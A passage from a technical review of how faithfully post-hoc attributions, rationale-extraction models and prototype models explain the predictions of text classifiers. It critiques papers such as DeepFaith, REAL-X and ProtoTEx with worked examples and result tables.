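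Shapley methods also need a value for v(S), the output when some words are missing. SHAP defines this as the classifier's average output given the words that remain. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that Kernel SHAP calculates this average as if the features were independent, but words depend on each other. After "a complete waste of", the next word is very likely to be "time" or "money", so learning that it is "time" should change little. Under independence, the gap could be filled by an unrelated word such as "violinist", and "time" may get credit for information that the earlier words already carried. Text researchers often skip the average and put a mask token in each gap, as Edin and colleagues did, but this brings back the problem of inputs unlike the training data.

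Reading a network's attention weights requires no baseline and no altered texts, which was part of their appeal as explanations. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention is not explanation, because the weights often disagreed with gradient scores and very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without training a model that would produce them, and that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. The two pairs disagreed partly about what counts as an explanation, and neither showed that attention weights are faithful in general.

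### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, groups the failures of post-hoc methods by which of two conditions they violate. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If masking a word changes the output by Δ, and the scores alone imply a change of Δ̂, then |Δ − Δ̂| must stay within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires the model's training to have covered the intervention. For example, a mask token is a valid stand-in for a missing word only if the model was trained on masked text.

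Guide Labs classifies gradient methods, including integrated gradients, as failing on agreement. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, but users want to know what happens when a whole word is removed. The two match only if the output changes almost linearly between the input with the word and the input without it, and ordinary training does not encourage this. SHAP and single-word deletion fail on validity, because they replace removed words with zeros, random words or masks that the model never learned to treat as missing information.

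Training on plenty of masked text can make every deletion valid, but when two words are redundant, no pair of scores can predict the effect of every deletion within a tight tolerance. The Shapley values of 0.5 predict that removing "tedious" alone will lower the output by 0.5, but the output doesn't change. Single-word deletion gives each word a score of 0, which is correct for removing either word alone but wrong for removing both, which lowers the output by 1. The best compromise is a score of one third for each word, which is off by one third for every deletion.

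Guide Labs' own system has a related difficulty. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, learned to generate text by filling in masked words, so the mask token already represents missing information. The paper defines a word's score as the change in output when the mask replaces it. But Guide Labs calculates the scores with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline, even though it had listed integrated gradients among the methods that fail agreement. It argues that the baseline matters more than the algorithm and that the path runs through states that occurred in training. The mask and the real word did occur in training, but a vector 40% of the way between them did not, because the training described in the paper replaces whole tokens and never blends them.

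The paper relies on earlier studies for its criticism of post-hoc word scores. It also reports large experiments of its own, but the four interpretability metrics it tracks as models grow all concern concepts, the human-readable topics that Steerling-8B uses internally. None measures whether a word's score predicts the effect of masking that word. The case for validity is sound in principle, and the experiments by Hase and colleagues support it, but Guide Labs' metrics don't show that its models' word scores are more faithful than those of other models.

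The paper also points out that two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so their scores for the same text can contradict each other even if every score is faithful. This is a problem for a researcher who reads the scores as facts about what makes film reviews negative, but not for someone checking one deployed classifier.

### Eight methods on the same classifiers

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared their own method, also called DeepFaith, with eight post-hoc methods on IMDb film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and AG News articles, sorted into four subjects. For each dataset they used a Transformer (the design behind modern language models) and an LSTM (an older kind of network that processes words in sequence). They ranked the nine methods from 1 to 9 on each of ten faithfulness measures, then averaged each method's ranks.

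The table shows results for one classifier per dataset and omits two of the eight methods. Gradient SHAP combines the slopes of integrated gradients with randomly sampled baselines.

| Method | IMDb Transformer: deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Average rank | AG News LSTM: deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.210 | 0.760 | 3.6 | 0.122 | 0.882 | 2.9 |
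| Gradient SHAP | 0.210 | 0.760 | 4.0 | 0.161 | 0.879 | 2.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.655 | 0.819 | 5.5 | 0.496 | 0.853 | 6.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.307 | 0.766 | 5.6 | 0.375 | 0.838 | 4.9 |
| Plain gradients | 0.363 | 0.770 | 5.9 | 0.375 | 0.838 | 4.7 |
| LIME | 0.638 | 0.817 | 6.8 | 0.284 | 0.908 | 4.6 |
| DeepFaith | 0.189 | 0.806 | 2.1 | 0.197 | 0.919 | 2.9 |

Attribution methods can perform very differently on the same classifier. Deleting words from IMDb reviews in the order given by occlusion (single-word deletion) produces a deletion AUC of 0.210. Kernel SHAP's order produces 0.655, so the classifier kept most of its confidence for much longer. Yet Kernel SHAP has the best insertion score on IMDb, and occlusion ties for the worst. The rankings also depend on the classifier. Among the eight existing methods, integrated gradients had the best average rank on the IMDb LSTM, at 3.3, but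 came fifth on the IMDb Transformer.

Some of the spread comes from the settings. Guo and colleagues ran LIME and Kernel SHAP with only ten altered texts per explanation, far too few to determine a separate score for each token in reviews of up to 200 tokens. Zhou and Shah found LIME the best of the established methods on comprehensiveness, so its last place on the IMDb Transformer is probably due more to the small number of samples than to LIME itself.

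Other results are harder to explain. On the AG News LSTM, integrated gradients and plain gradients match to three decimal places on eight of the ten measures, which is surprising for two different calculations and may indicate an error. With the settings listed, occlusion and feature ablation (not shown in the table) both remove one unit at a time, but their deletion AUCs on the AG News Transformer are 0.163 and 0.554, perhaps because the two programs removed different units.

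DeepFaith's own lead needs caution for a different reason, because the ten measures used to rank it were also used to select its training examples. It is a second neural network that learns to produce word scores. Guo and colleagues collect explanations from existing methods, discard near-duplicates and any that do badly on the ten measures, and train the network to imitate the rest. They then train it to make the total score of a set of words track the fall in the classifier's output when that set is removed. Its high ranks therefore show that it learned what it was trained to do. Once trained, it is fast, taking 0.4 milliseconds per text on the AG News Transformer compared with 58 for integrated gradients. But it doesn't run the classifier when it explains a new text, so it would miss any unusual classifier behaviour that its training examples didn't contain.

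Guo and colleagues also offer a proof that a single set of scores can be the best on all ten measures. The proof assumes that some set of scores correlates as well as possible with the drops in output for every collection of deletions. This assumption fails when either "tedious" or "dreary" alone is enough to maintain the output. Deleting nothing, then "tedious", then both words lowers the output by 0, 0 and 1, so the correlation is perfect only if "tedious" scores zero and "dreary" scores above zero. If "dreary" is deleted first, the correlation is perfect only if "dreary" scores zero and "tedious" scores above zero.

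## Is a prediction made only from selected words faithfully explained by them?

Rationale extraction avoids estimating what each word contributed to the predictor's output. If the predictor gets only "a tedious mess", it can't have used "Tuesday". But the selector processed "Tuesday" and the other 31 words before choosing those three. Whether the three words explain the prediction depends on how much of the decision the selector had already made.

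### Training a selector without marked words

In the model by Lei and colleagues, usually called RNP after the paper's title, the selector gives each word a probability of selection. During training it draws a 0 or a 1 for each word, and the predictor receives only the words that drew a 1. The model learns by reducing this cost:

cost(z) = ‖pred(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the text, y is the true rating, zₜ is the draw for word t, and pred is the predictor's output. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises every selected word, and the third penalises every switch between selected and unselected text, which favours phrases over scattered words.

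Lei and colleagues set λ₂, the penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words, to twice λ₁, the penalty for each selected word. In the film review, which has 39 tokens counting punctuation, selecting "a tedious mess" gives a penalty of 3λ₁ for length and 4λ₁ for two switches, or 7λ₁. Selecting "handsome", "story" and "mess" also takes three words but needs six switches, so the penalty is 15λ₁.

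The selector is hard to train. Neural networks normally learn through small adjustments to their settings, each of which slightly lowers the error. But a word is either in the rationale or out of it, so there is no slight change to measure. Averaging over all possible rationales would solve this, but a text of 39 tokens has about 550 billion of them. Lei and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, a technique that draws a few rationales per text, computes the training loss for each, and adjusts the selector to make high-loss rationales less likely.

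The training signal is noisy because the loss is computed for the whole selection, not for each word. If "a tedious Tuesday" happens to give a good prediction, the update favours "Tuesday" along with "tedious". *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of training as high in variance and very sensitive to its settings.

When training succeeds, a few words can be enough for the task. In a second experiment, Lei and colleagues searched a technical forum for similar questions. Rationales containing about a tenth of the text scored 53.6 and 54.6 on mean average precision, a measure of search quality, compared with 53.0 for the full question bodies.

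### Gates, budgets and separate training

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) replaces the yes-or-no draw with a gate that can take any value from 0 to 1. Its method, HardKuma, starts with a probability distribution between 0 and 1 whose shape the selector controls. It stretches that range slightly at both ends, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then draws a number and clips it to between 0 and 1. With the paper's example distribution, the gate is exactly 0 about 16% of the time and exactly 1 about 21% of the time. Between those two values, the gate changes smoothly with the selector's settings, so ordinary training works.

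HardKuma also has an exact formula for the expected number of selected words, which lets the user specify what share of the text to select. On beer reviews, 89.8% of the words it selected for palate were in sentences that annotators had marked as about palate, compared with 80.5% for a reimplementation of RNP that selected the same share of text. The gains for look and smell were smaller.

The gates can stay fractional after training. A word with a gate of 0.3 reaches the predictor at reduced strength. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a nonzero gate as selected, so a plain highlight would make this word look the same as one with a gate of 1.

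L2X, which Jianbo Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, fixes the maximum number of selected words, k, in advance. It selects them with k soft draws, each of which puts most of its weight on one word but still allows ordinary training. People use L2X as a post-hoc method because it can learn to reproduce an existing classifier's outputs, but it trains a new predictor to do so.

Those draws use a random-number technique called Gumbel-softmax, which has become common in rationale extraction. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) applied it to RNP to make training faster and more stable. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses a "straight-through" version, in which the predictor receives a strict selection but training proceeds as if the selection were soft. The paper's length penalty is the squared difference between the number of selected words and a target, so it penalizes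 rationales that are too short as well as those that are too long.

Jain and colleagues avoid joint training with a pipeline called FRESH. It first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and scores the words using that classifier's attention weights or gradients. It then keeps either the k top-scoring words or the run of k words with the highest total score, and trains a new classifier on the selected words alone. The scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, because they are used only to choose text for the second. Jain and colleagues report that variants of FRESH predicted better than jointly trained models across five datasets, with 10% to 30% of the text kept.

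Similar pipelines are now appearing in applied work. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) trains one model to extract sentences word for word from a report and another to make the prediction. It tests the second model with only the extracted sentences and with the full report added. When the full report is added, the prediction can depend on text that was not extracted.

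### What exclusion guarantees

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls "certification of exclusion" the main advantage of predicting only from selected words. If the selection stays fixed, replacing any unselected word can't change the predictor's output, whereas post-hoc attribution offers no comparable guarantee.

To guarantee that a prediction depends only on the selected words, the predictor must encode those words by themselves. Networks such as BERT use the surrounding words to encode each word, so if a system encodes the whole review first, the vectors it passes on for "a tedious mess" may also contain information from the unselected "half-empty".

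Even with a strict predictor, the rationale does not explain why the selector chose those words. The prediction comes from pred(sel(x), x), and sel(x) depends on the entire text. For example, changing "half-empty" to "packed" in the film review might lead the selector to choose "The photography is handsome" instead of "a tedious mess". The prediction would then become positive because of a word that appears in neither rationale.

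*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) says its design ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification. This holds for the predictor's step but not necessarily for the whole system. Jain and colleagues are more careful, calling FRESH's rationales faithful with respect to the final classifier.

### A comma for one class, a full stop for the other

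The selector can make the whole decision. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector and predictor that learn a shared code, such as a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. In the film review, the selector processes all 39 tokens, classifies the review as negative based on "a tedious mess", and selects only the comma after "handsome". The predictor has learned that a lone comma means "negative", so it gives the right answer.

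The predictor is as accurate as the selector's hidden classification allows. The rationale would also score perfectly on sufficiency, since the comma alone reproduces the prediction. Exclusion holds too, because the predictor used only the comma. But the comma doesn't show the reader why the review counts as negative.

The penalties in RNP encourage this code. If λ₂ is twice λ₁, the penalty is 5λ₁ for selecting only the comma and 7λ₁ for selecting "a tedious mess". A target length wouldn't prevent the code either, because the selector could add two arbitrary words to the comma.

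Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training a selector and predictor jointly, with a penalty that grows with the number of selected features, favours selections that encode the prediction. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input, and the position of the selected feature encodes the class for the predictor. The argument extends to uncertain labels because different selections can represent different probabilities. A 39-token review has about 550 billion possible selections, more than enough to distinguish a probability of 0.94 from 0.93.

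A second proof concerns features that determine which other features matter. Suppose a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. The selector can check the troponin level and pass only the relevant scan to the predictor. The predictor does well, but the doctor never learns that troponin affected the prediction.

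Both proofs describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Jethani and colleagues therefore tested trained models on images of handwritten digits. To detect codes, they trained an evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being hidden. Because the hiding was random, the positions of the visible pixels gave no information about the digit, and EVAL-X could learn only from the pixels' values. The table compares each method's accuracy with its own predictor to its accuracy when EVAL-X classifies the same selections. INVASE is another jointly trained method.

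| Method | Accuracy with own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel selected | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X, a jointly trained control | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X distinguished between ten digits using one pixel per image, with 96% accuracy. No single pixel contains that much information, so the selected pixel's position must have conveyed the answer. With EVAL-X, accuracy fell to about chance.

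Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. It trains the predictor on random selections, as with EVAL-X, and rewards the selector for choosing features that this predictor can use. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so the two can't develop a code. In three artificial datasets, one feature determined which of two formulas produced the label. REAL-X selected that feature every time, compared with 24% to 62% of the time for the jointly trained methods. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29. The radiologists' ranking measures plausibility, so the EVAL-X results are the better evidence that REAL-X avoids codes.

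None of these experiments used text, and training on random halves would prepare an evaluator poorly for short rationales. A random selection from 39 tokens contains three or fewer only about once in 55 million draws, so the evaluator would almost never be trained on anything as short as "a tedious mess". Jethani and colleagues did check EVAL-X against separate models trained for individual selections and found similar results. For text, it would probably be safer to vary the share of hidden words from none to all, as some of the masked training described earlier does.

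FRESH reduces the risk of a code because its selector gets no feedback from the final predictor, so training does not reward the selector for developing one. But a code could still arise by accident. FRESH scores the words using the attention or gradients of a first classifier that has already predicted a label. If those scores happen to be higher for commas in negative reviews, the second classifier can learn that pattern. Jethani and colleagues make the same criticism of ROAR.

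### Evidence left outside the selection

If the selector passes on a comma, the real evidence stays behind in the unselected text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this to discourage codes. It adds a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector then incurs a penalty:

penalty = max(predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h, 0)

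A loss measures prediction error, and h is the margin by which the complement predictor's loss should exceed the predictor's. Suppose h is 0.5 and the predictor's loss is 0.1. If the selector picks the comma, "a tedious mess" remains outside the selection, the complement predictor's loss is also 0.1, and the penalty is 0.5. If the selector picks "a tedious mess", the complement predictor does no better than chance, so its loss rises to about 0.7 and the penalty is zero.

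The paper proves that a selection is optimal for this objective if it is sufficient and compact and leaves too little evidence outside. Such a selection may not exist. For example, if a long review repeats its verdict in every paragraph, any short rationale will leave evidence outside. The penalty also doesn't control how the predictor uses the words it receives. If the selector picks "a tedious mess" and a comma, the complement predictor fails as intended, but the predictor may still rely on the comma.

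*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports that the third network improved both accuracy and rationales. In one example, a reviewer calls a beer "really cloudy" and says it looks "pretty gross". RNP selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". The full model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing", which makes much more sense to a reader.

The full model also includes a conventional classifier that reads the entire review and gives its predicted label to the selector. The label is meant to help the selector find the right evidence, but the paper acknowledges that it also makes it easier for the selector to use codes and makes the complement predictor more necessary. The classifier makes its prediction before the selector chooses any words, and the rationale doesn't explain that prediction.

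Testing the leftover text also works without a trained selector. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) applies this idea to an ordinary classifier after training. For each text, the method searches for a mask that keeps the probability of the class high for the selected words and low for the rest, and favours connected passages. The classifier doesn't change during the search, so it can't learn a code. But the search blends words with padding tokens, which gives the classifier unfamiliar inputs, a common problem with such tests. Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise and favour smooth masks to limit this.

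### Locked into a poor choice

A selector and predictor can also settle on real but inferior evidence. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this interlocking. Suppose the selector starts by choosing the sentence about the half-empty cinema, and the predictor learns that such reviews tend to be negative. The predictor has not been trained on sentences like "the story is a tedious mess", so it does badly when the selector chooses one. The selector then goes back to choosing the cinema sentence, which trains the predictor further on sentences of that kind.

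The paper illustrates the trap with a small table of losses, where lower is better.

| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Sentence 1 is the better evidence, but if both networks begin with sentence 2, neither can improve by changing alone. Gradual change doesn't help either. Let π be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1. The expected loss is 20 − 19π with the first predictor and 2 + 8π with the second. Even with the better predictor for each π, the loss rises from 2 at π = 0 to 7.3 at π = ⅔ before it falls to 1 at π = 1, so training that only lowers the loss will stay at 2.

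The paper proves more generally that the best achievable loss is a concave function of the selector's probabilities, π. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in π, and taking the lowest of these lines at each π gives a curve that bulges upward, with its low points at the ends.

The proposed remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities. This predictor keeps learning from sentences that the selector rarely picks. Training also pushes the two predictors towards similar performance. The system discards the second predictor after training, so the final prediction still uses only the selected sentences.

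Interlocking harms accuracy and plausibility more than faithfulness, because the highlighted sentence is still the evidence the predictor used. A code is worse, because the highlighted text isn't evidence for the label.

### Spurious cues

Sometimes the selected words predict the label well but for the wrong reason. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a beer review with a positive score for smell. The sentence about smell is the right evidence, but beers that smell good often taste good too, so the sentence about palate may predict the score equally well. In that case, training a selector only for accuracy does not favor the sentence about smell.

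Their remedy needs data from different environments, such as different brands of beer. In their numerical example, the smell sentence, the palate sentence and the overall verdict each predict the smell score with 90% accuracy. In a second environment, the share of favourable smell sentences rises from 50% to 60%, and only the smell sentence keeps the same relationship to the score. A favourable smell sentence still means a positive score 90% of the time, while the figure rises to 92.6% for the overall verdict and 91.2% for the palate sentence.

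INVRAT trains two predictors on the same rationale, one of which is also told the environment, in this case the brand. If knowing the brand improves the prediction, the rationale contains an unstable cue, and the selector incurs a penalty.

INVRAT is for people who want a model to stop using spurious cues. It changes what the model relies on but not how faithfully its rationales reflect its behaviour. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale based on a spurious cue may still be faithful.

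Spurious cues also matter when interpreting RNP's original results. Ratings for different aspects of a beer were strongly correlated (63.5% on average), so Lei and colleagues trained on a subset of reviews chosen to weaken the correlation. With that subset, 80% to 96% of the selected words were in the right sentences. On the original correlated data, *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan and Yu, 2025) lists comparable figures of 25% to 45% for RNP. Those experiments also used positive and negative labels instead of ratings, so the correlation may not explain the whole drop.

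### Pretrained language models

RNP and most of its successors used small recurrent networks. Yuan and Yu found that replacing such a network with BERT, a stronger language model, led to worse word choices. They compared rationales for a beer's aroma with the words that people had marked, using F1, which combines the share of selected words that are correct with the share of correct words that are selected. With BERT, RNP's F1 fell from 41.8 to 32.0 and INVRAT's from 44.1 to 33.2.

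They also counted failures, meaning correct predictions whose rationales consisted largely of punctuation and words such as articles and prepositions. BERT with RNP failed on 12.4% of test reviews by their strictest definition and on 69.8% by their loosest. The loosest definition is too broad. Under it, a rationale is meaningless if at least 30% of its tokens are of these kinds and it recovers no more than 30% of the human-marked words. "A tedious mess" would meet the first condition because one of its three words is an article, and short rationales often meet the second because they miss most of a long marked passage. The strictest definition requires at least half the tokens to be of these kinds, so the 12.4% figure is better evidence of a real problem.

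Yuan and Yu blame the way BERT mixes information between words. In its final layer, the vectors for different words are so similar that the selector cannot easily separate "tedious" from "a". This probably also makes codes easier, since the vector at a comma may contain enough information about the whole review to reveal its label.

Their alternative, PLMR, divides BERT's 12 layers between the two tasks. The first seven select words, and two of those layers discard irrelevant tokens. The remaining five predict the label, and extra training on full texts discourages them from adapting to bad rationales. The table gives results on the correlated beer data with about 10% of the text selected. Yuan and Yu took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper.

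| Method, all with BERT | F1, appearance | F1, aroma | F1, palate | Accuracy, aroma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 | 84.0% |
| INVRAT | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.9 | 90.0% |
| A2R | 34.3 | 41.2 | 34.6 | 85.5% |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 | 85.5% |

For aroma, PLMR's F1 is twice RNP's, but its accuracy is only 1.5 points higher. INVRAT has the best accuracy but nearly the worst F1. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the selected words make sense. F1 measures plausibility, so it can't show whether the rationales are faithful.

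PLMR may also weaken the exclusion guarantee, because its selector masks vectors that earlier layers have already mixed with information from the whole review. The paper writes the prediction as a function of the masked text, which would preserve the guarantee, but a predictor made from BERT's later layers would normally receive the mixed vectors. The vectors for "a tedious mess" could then contain information about "half-empty", even if the mask excluded that word. Encoding the selected words again from scratch, as FRESH does, would prevent this.

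## When does a prototype misrepresent the prediction it is meant to explain?

Prototype models have no selector, so the classifier processes the whole text. The explanation consists of training texts that the model supposedly treated as similar. It can misrepresent the prediction by showing a prototype that hardly affected the result, or by representing an influential prototype with the wrong text. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, found both faults in ProtoTEx and a similar model, proto-lm, although the papers that introduced these models call their explanations faithful.

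### From a text to a class score

Like most prototype models, ProtoTEx, by Das and colleagues, uses a pretrained language model as its encoder. It multiplies the text's closeness to each prototype by a learned weight, which sets how much the prototype counts for or against a class. The sum is the class's score:

score(c) = Σ W(c, j) × M(j)

Here M(j) is the closeness of the text to prototype j, and W(c, j) is the weight of prototype j for class c. A standard formula called softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 3 to every class's score doesn't change them.

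Training adjusts the encoder, the prototypes and the weights. Besides the usual penalty for wrong predictions, Das and colleagues use one penalty that pulls each prototype towards at least one training text and another that pulls each training text towards at least one prototype. These penalties alone let the prototypes bunch together. When the five training texts nearest to each of 20 prototypes were listed, only 17 of a possible 100 were distinct. Normalising the distances raised the number of distinct texts to 88.

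### Smaller units of comparison

ProtoTEx encodes its whole input as one unit. Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, argue that this is too coarse for a review such as "The visuals were stunning, but the plot was too predictable", because one match can reflect only the overall sentiment. Several newer models compare smaller pieces of the input with prototypes.

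ProtoryNet, which Dat Hong and colleagues published in 2023, matches each sentence to a prototype and models the sequence of prototypes, which they call a trajectory.

Wei and Zhu's own model, *ProtoLens* (2025), extracts a separate span for each prototype. It slides a window of a few words along the text and measures how similar each window is to the prototype. A small network uses those similarities to choose the position and width of the span. The model then encodes the text again with everything outside the span masked, and compares the result with the prototype.

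*ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name for texts that need several labels at once, such as a hotel review that says "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude". The model splits sentences at commas and semicolons, assigns each piece to its closest prototype, and adds up the prototypes' label scores. But it recomputes these scores for each document, using attention and further network layers, so the same prototype could support different labels in different reviews. Nareti and colleagues call the model "semi-interpretable" for this kind of reason.

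A smaller unit narrows down where in the text the match occurred. It doesn't show which match mattered most to the prediction.

### The closest prototype may contribute little

To explain a prediction, Das and colleagues rank the prototypes by closeness to the input and show training texts for the closest few. Koulogeorge and colleagues point out that the class score depends on closeness multiplied by a weight, which a ranking by closeness leaves out.

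Suppose a model with two prototypes classifies the film review from the first section. All the numbers are invented.

| Prototype | Nearest training review | Closeness | Weight for "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Gorgeous scenery, and a plot that bores you to tears." | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| B | "We nearly had the cinema to ourselves, and I soon knew why." | 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.40 |

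The score for "negative" is 2.76, which gives a probability of 94% if the score for "positive" is zero. Prototype A is closer, so a user who sees only one example sees the complaint about the plot. But removing A would lower the probability only to 92%, while removing B would lower it to 59%. The prediction depends mostly on B, and the user doesn't see its nearest example, which is about an empty cinema.

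Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, report how their model, Proto-Trex, handled the input "I really like the good food and kind service here." Among the four prototypes with the largest contributions, the most similar to the input was a review praising a restaurant's welcome, food and service. Its similarity was 0.90 but its weight was only 1.21, so it contributed about 1.1. The largest contribution, 4.2, came from a review that begins "Oliver Rocks! Great hidden gem" and mentions neither food nor service. Its similarity was 0.52 and its weight was 8.07.

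Proto-Trex ranks prototypes by contribution, so its users see the "Oliver Rocks!" review first. This order is more faithful but looks worse, so a developer who chose between the two orders by how sensible they seemed would probably pick the unfaithful one.

The two worked examples for ProtoLens show the same effect on a smaller scale. In a negative review, the most similar prototype had a similarity of 0.676 and a weight of −0.809, and another had 0.657 and −0.956. Multiplying similarity by weight gives −0.55 for the first and −0.63 for the second, so the less similar prototype contributed more to the prediction. ProtoLens displays both similarity and weight, so a careful user could work this out.

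Negative weights add a further difficulty because a class can win when the text counts heavily against the alternative. If the score for "negative" is 0.2 and the score for "positive" is −2.5, the probability of "negative" is again 94%, but the contributions to the "negative" score explain almost none of it. Koulogeorge and colleagues show an example of this ambiguity in a ProtoTEx model with five prototypes.

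ProtoPatient, a model by Betty van Aken and colleagues, predicts diagnoses from clinical notes. It has one prototype per diagnosis and doesn't weight its prototypes, so the closest one always belongs to the highest-scoring diagnosis.

### The displayed text took no part in the calculation

For each prototype, ProtoTEx and proto-lm display the training text whose encoding is nearest to it. Koulogeorge and colleagues object that this encoding is not used to compute the prediction.

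Replacing a prototype with the review displayed for it can change the predicted probability. Suppose the film review has a closeness of 0.60 to prototype B but only 0.35 to the encoding of the cinema review displayed for B. If the model had used that encoding as prototype B, B's contribution would have been 1.40, and the probability of "negative" would have been 85% instead of 94%.

Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and the encoding of its displayed text in ProtoTEx and proto-lm, using film-review sentences graded from very negative to very positive (SST5) and abstracts of cancer research (HoC). Every distance was above zero, which was almost certain in advance because a vector of several hundred freely learned numbers will hardly ever coincide with the encoding of a real text. The distances also have no natural scale, so they don't show how badly the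 examples mislead a reader. It would be more informative to count how many predictions change when these encodings replace the prototypes.

ProtoPatient had smaller gaps. Koulogeorge and colleagues suggest that this is partly because each of its prototypes starts training as the average encoding of texts from its class.

Some newer designs have a version of the same problem. During training, ProtoLens moves each prototype towards the average encoding of three representative sentences. This narrows the gap between the prototype and the sentences, and Wei and Zhu found that it also raised accuracy on IMDb film reviews from 88.6% to 90.3%. But the average generally doesn't match the encoding of any of the three sentences. ProtoSiTex shows something even further removed from the calculation, a summary of the pieces nearest to each prototype written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model.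 The summary may be easier to read than the pieces, but it can omit or obscure what they have in common.

### Two repairs

Koulogeorge and colleagues propose a fix for each fault. They rank prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class, W × M, and remove negative weights so that no prototype can count against a class. After training, they also project the prototypes, replacing each one with the encoding of its nearest training text, so that the vector the model uses is the encoding of the displayed text.

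*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) also uses the word "projection", but its procedure only attaches a training text to each prototype for display and leaves the prototype unchanged.

Proto-Trex did most of this in 2021. Friedrich and colleagues ranked prototypes by contribution, restricted the weights to discourage negative reasoning, projected the prototypes in their sentence-level models, and then retrained the final layer to suit the new positions. They didn't project in their word-level models, including the one based on GPT-2, because projection worked badly, so the nearest text in those models only approximates the prototype.

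With CLIP's text encoder, projection reduced Proto-Trex's accuracy from 93.4% to 87.2% on restaurant and business reviews, from 73.6% to 63.5% on film reviews, and from 80.7% to 67.8% on toxic comments.

Koulogeorge and colleagues report smaller losses in accuracy on average. They applied both repairs together to three prototype models, each built on three to five language models, and tested them on up to five tasks. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

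| Prototype model | Average change | Largest fall | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| proto-lm | +0.72 | −5.5 | +9.7 |
| ProtoTEx | −2.94 | −14.5 | +2.3 |
| ProtoPatient | +0.64 | −4.1 | +4.3 |

The individual results actually average about −3.1 for ProtoTEx and +0.7 for ProtoPatient, but this doesn't change the conclusion. Proto-lm's gain depends heavily on one result, a rise from 84.3% to 94.0% with BERT on the cancer abstracts. Without it, the average gain is 0.3 points.

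The paper's claim that the repairs don't compromise performance is hard to accept for ProtoTEx. Its accuracy on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 77.6% to 63.1% with the language model BART and from 66.7% to 53.0% with BERT, little better than guessing between two answers. With ELECTRA and Llama-2, no task lost more than 3.5 points.

Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that the problem arises because ProtoTEx doesn't assign its prototypes to classes. Each proto-lm prototype belongs to a class, and projection considers only training texts from that class. Without this restriction, a ProtoTEx prototype might be projected onto a text from a different class than the one it had learned to support.

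The ban on negative weights may also cause prototypes to misrepresent predictions. According to the ProtoTEx paper's appendix, the model multiplies its weights by distances rather than similarities. Suppose a review is at distance 1 from a negative prototype and distance 4 from a positive one. A negative weight on the first distance would make a nearby negative prototype lower the "negative" score less than a distant one. Without negative weights, the model has to count distance from the positive prototype as evidence for "negative". The largest contribution to the "negative" score then comes from the positive prototype, so ranking prototypes by contribution would explain a negative prediction with a positive review. Converting distances to similarities first, as proto-lm does, avoids this.

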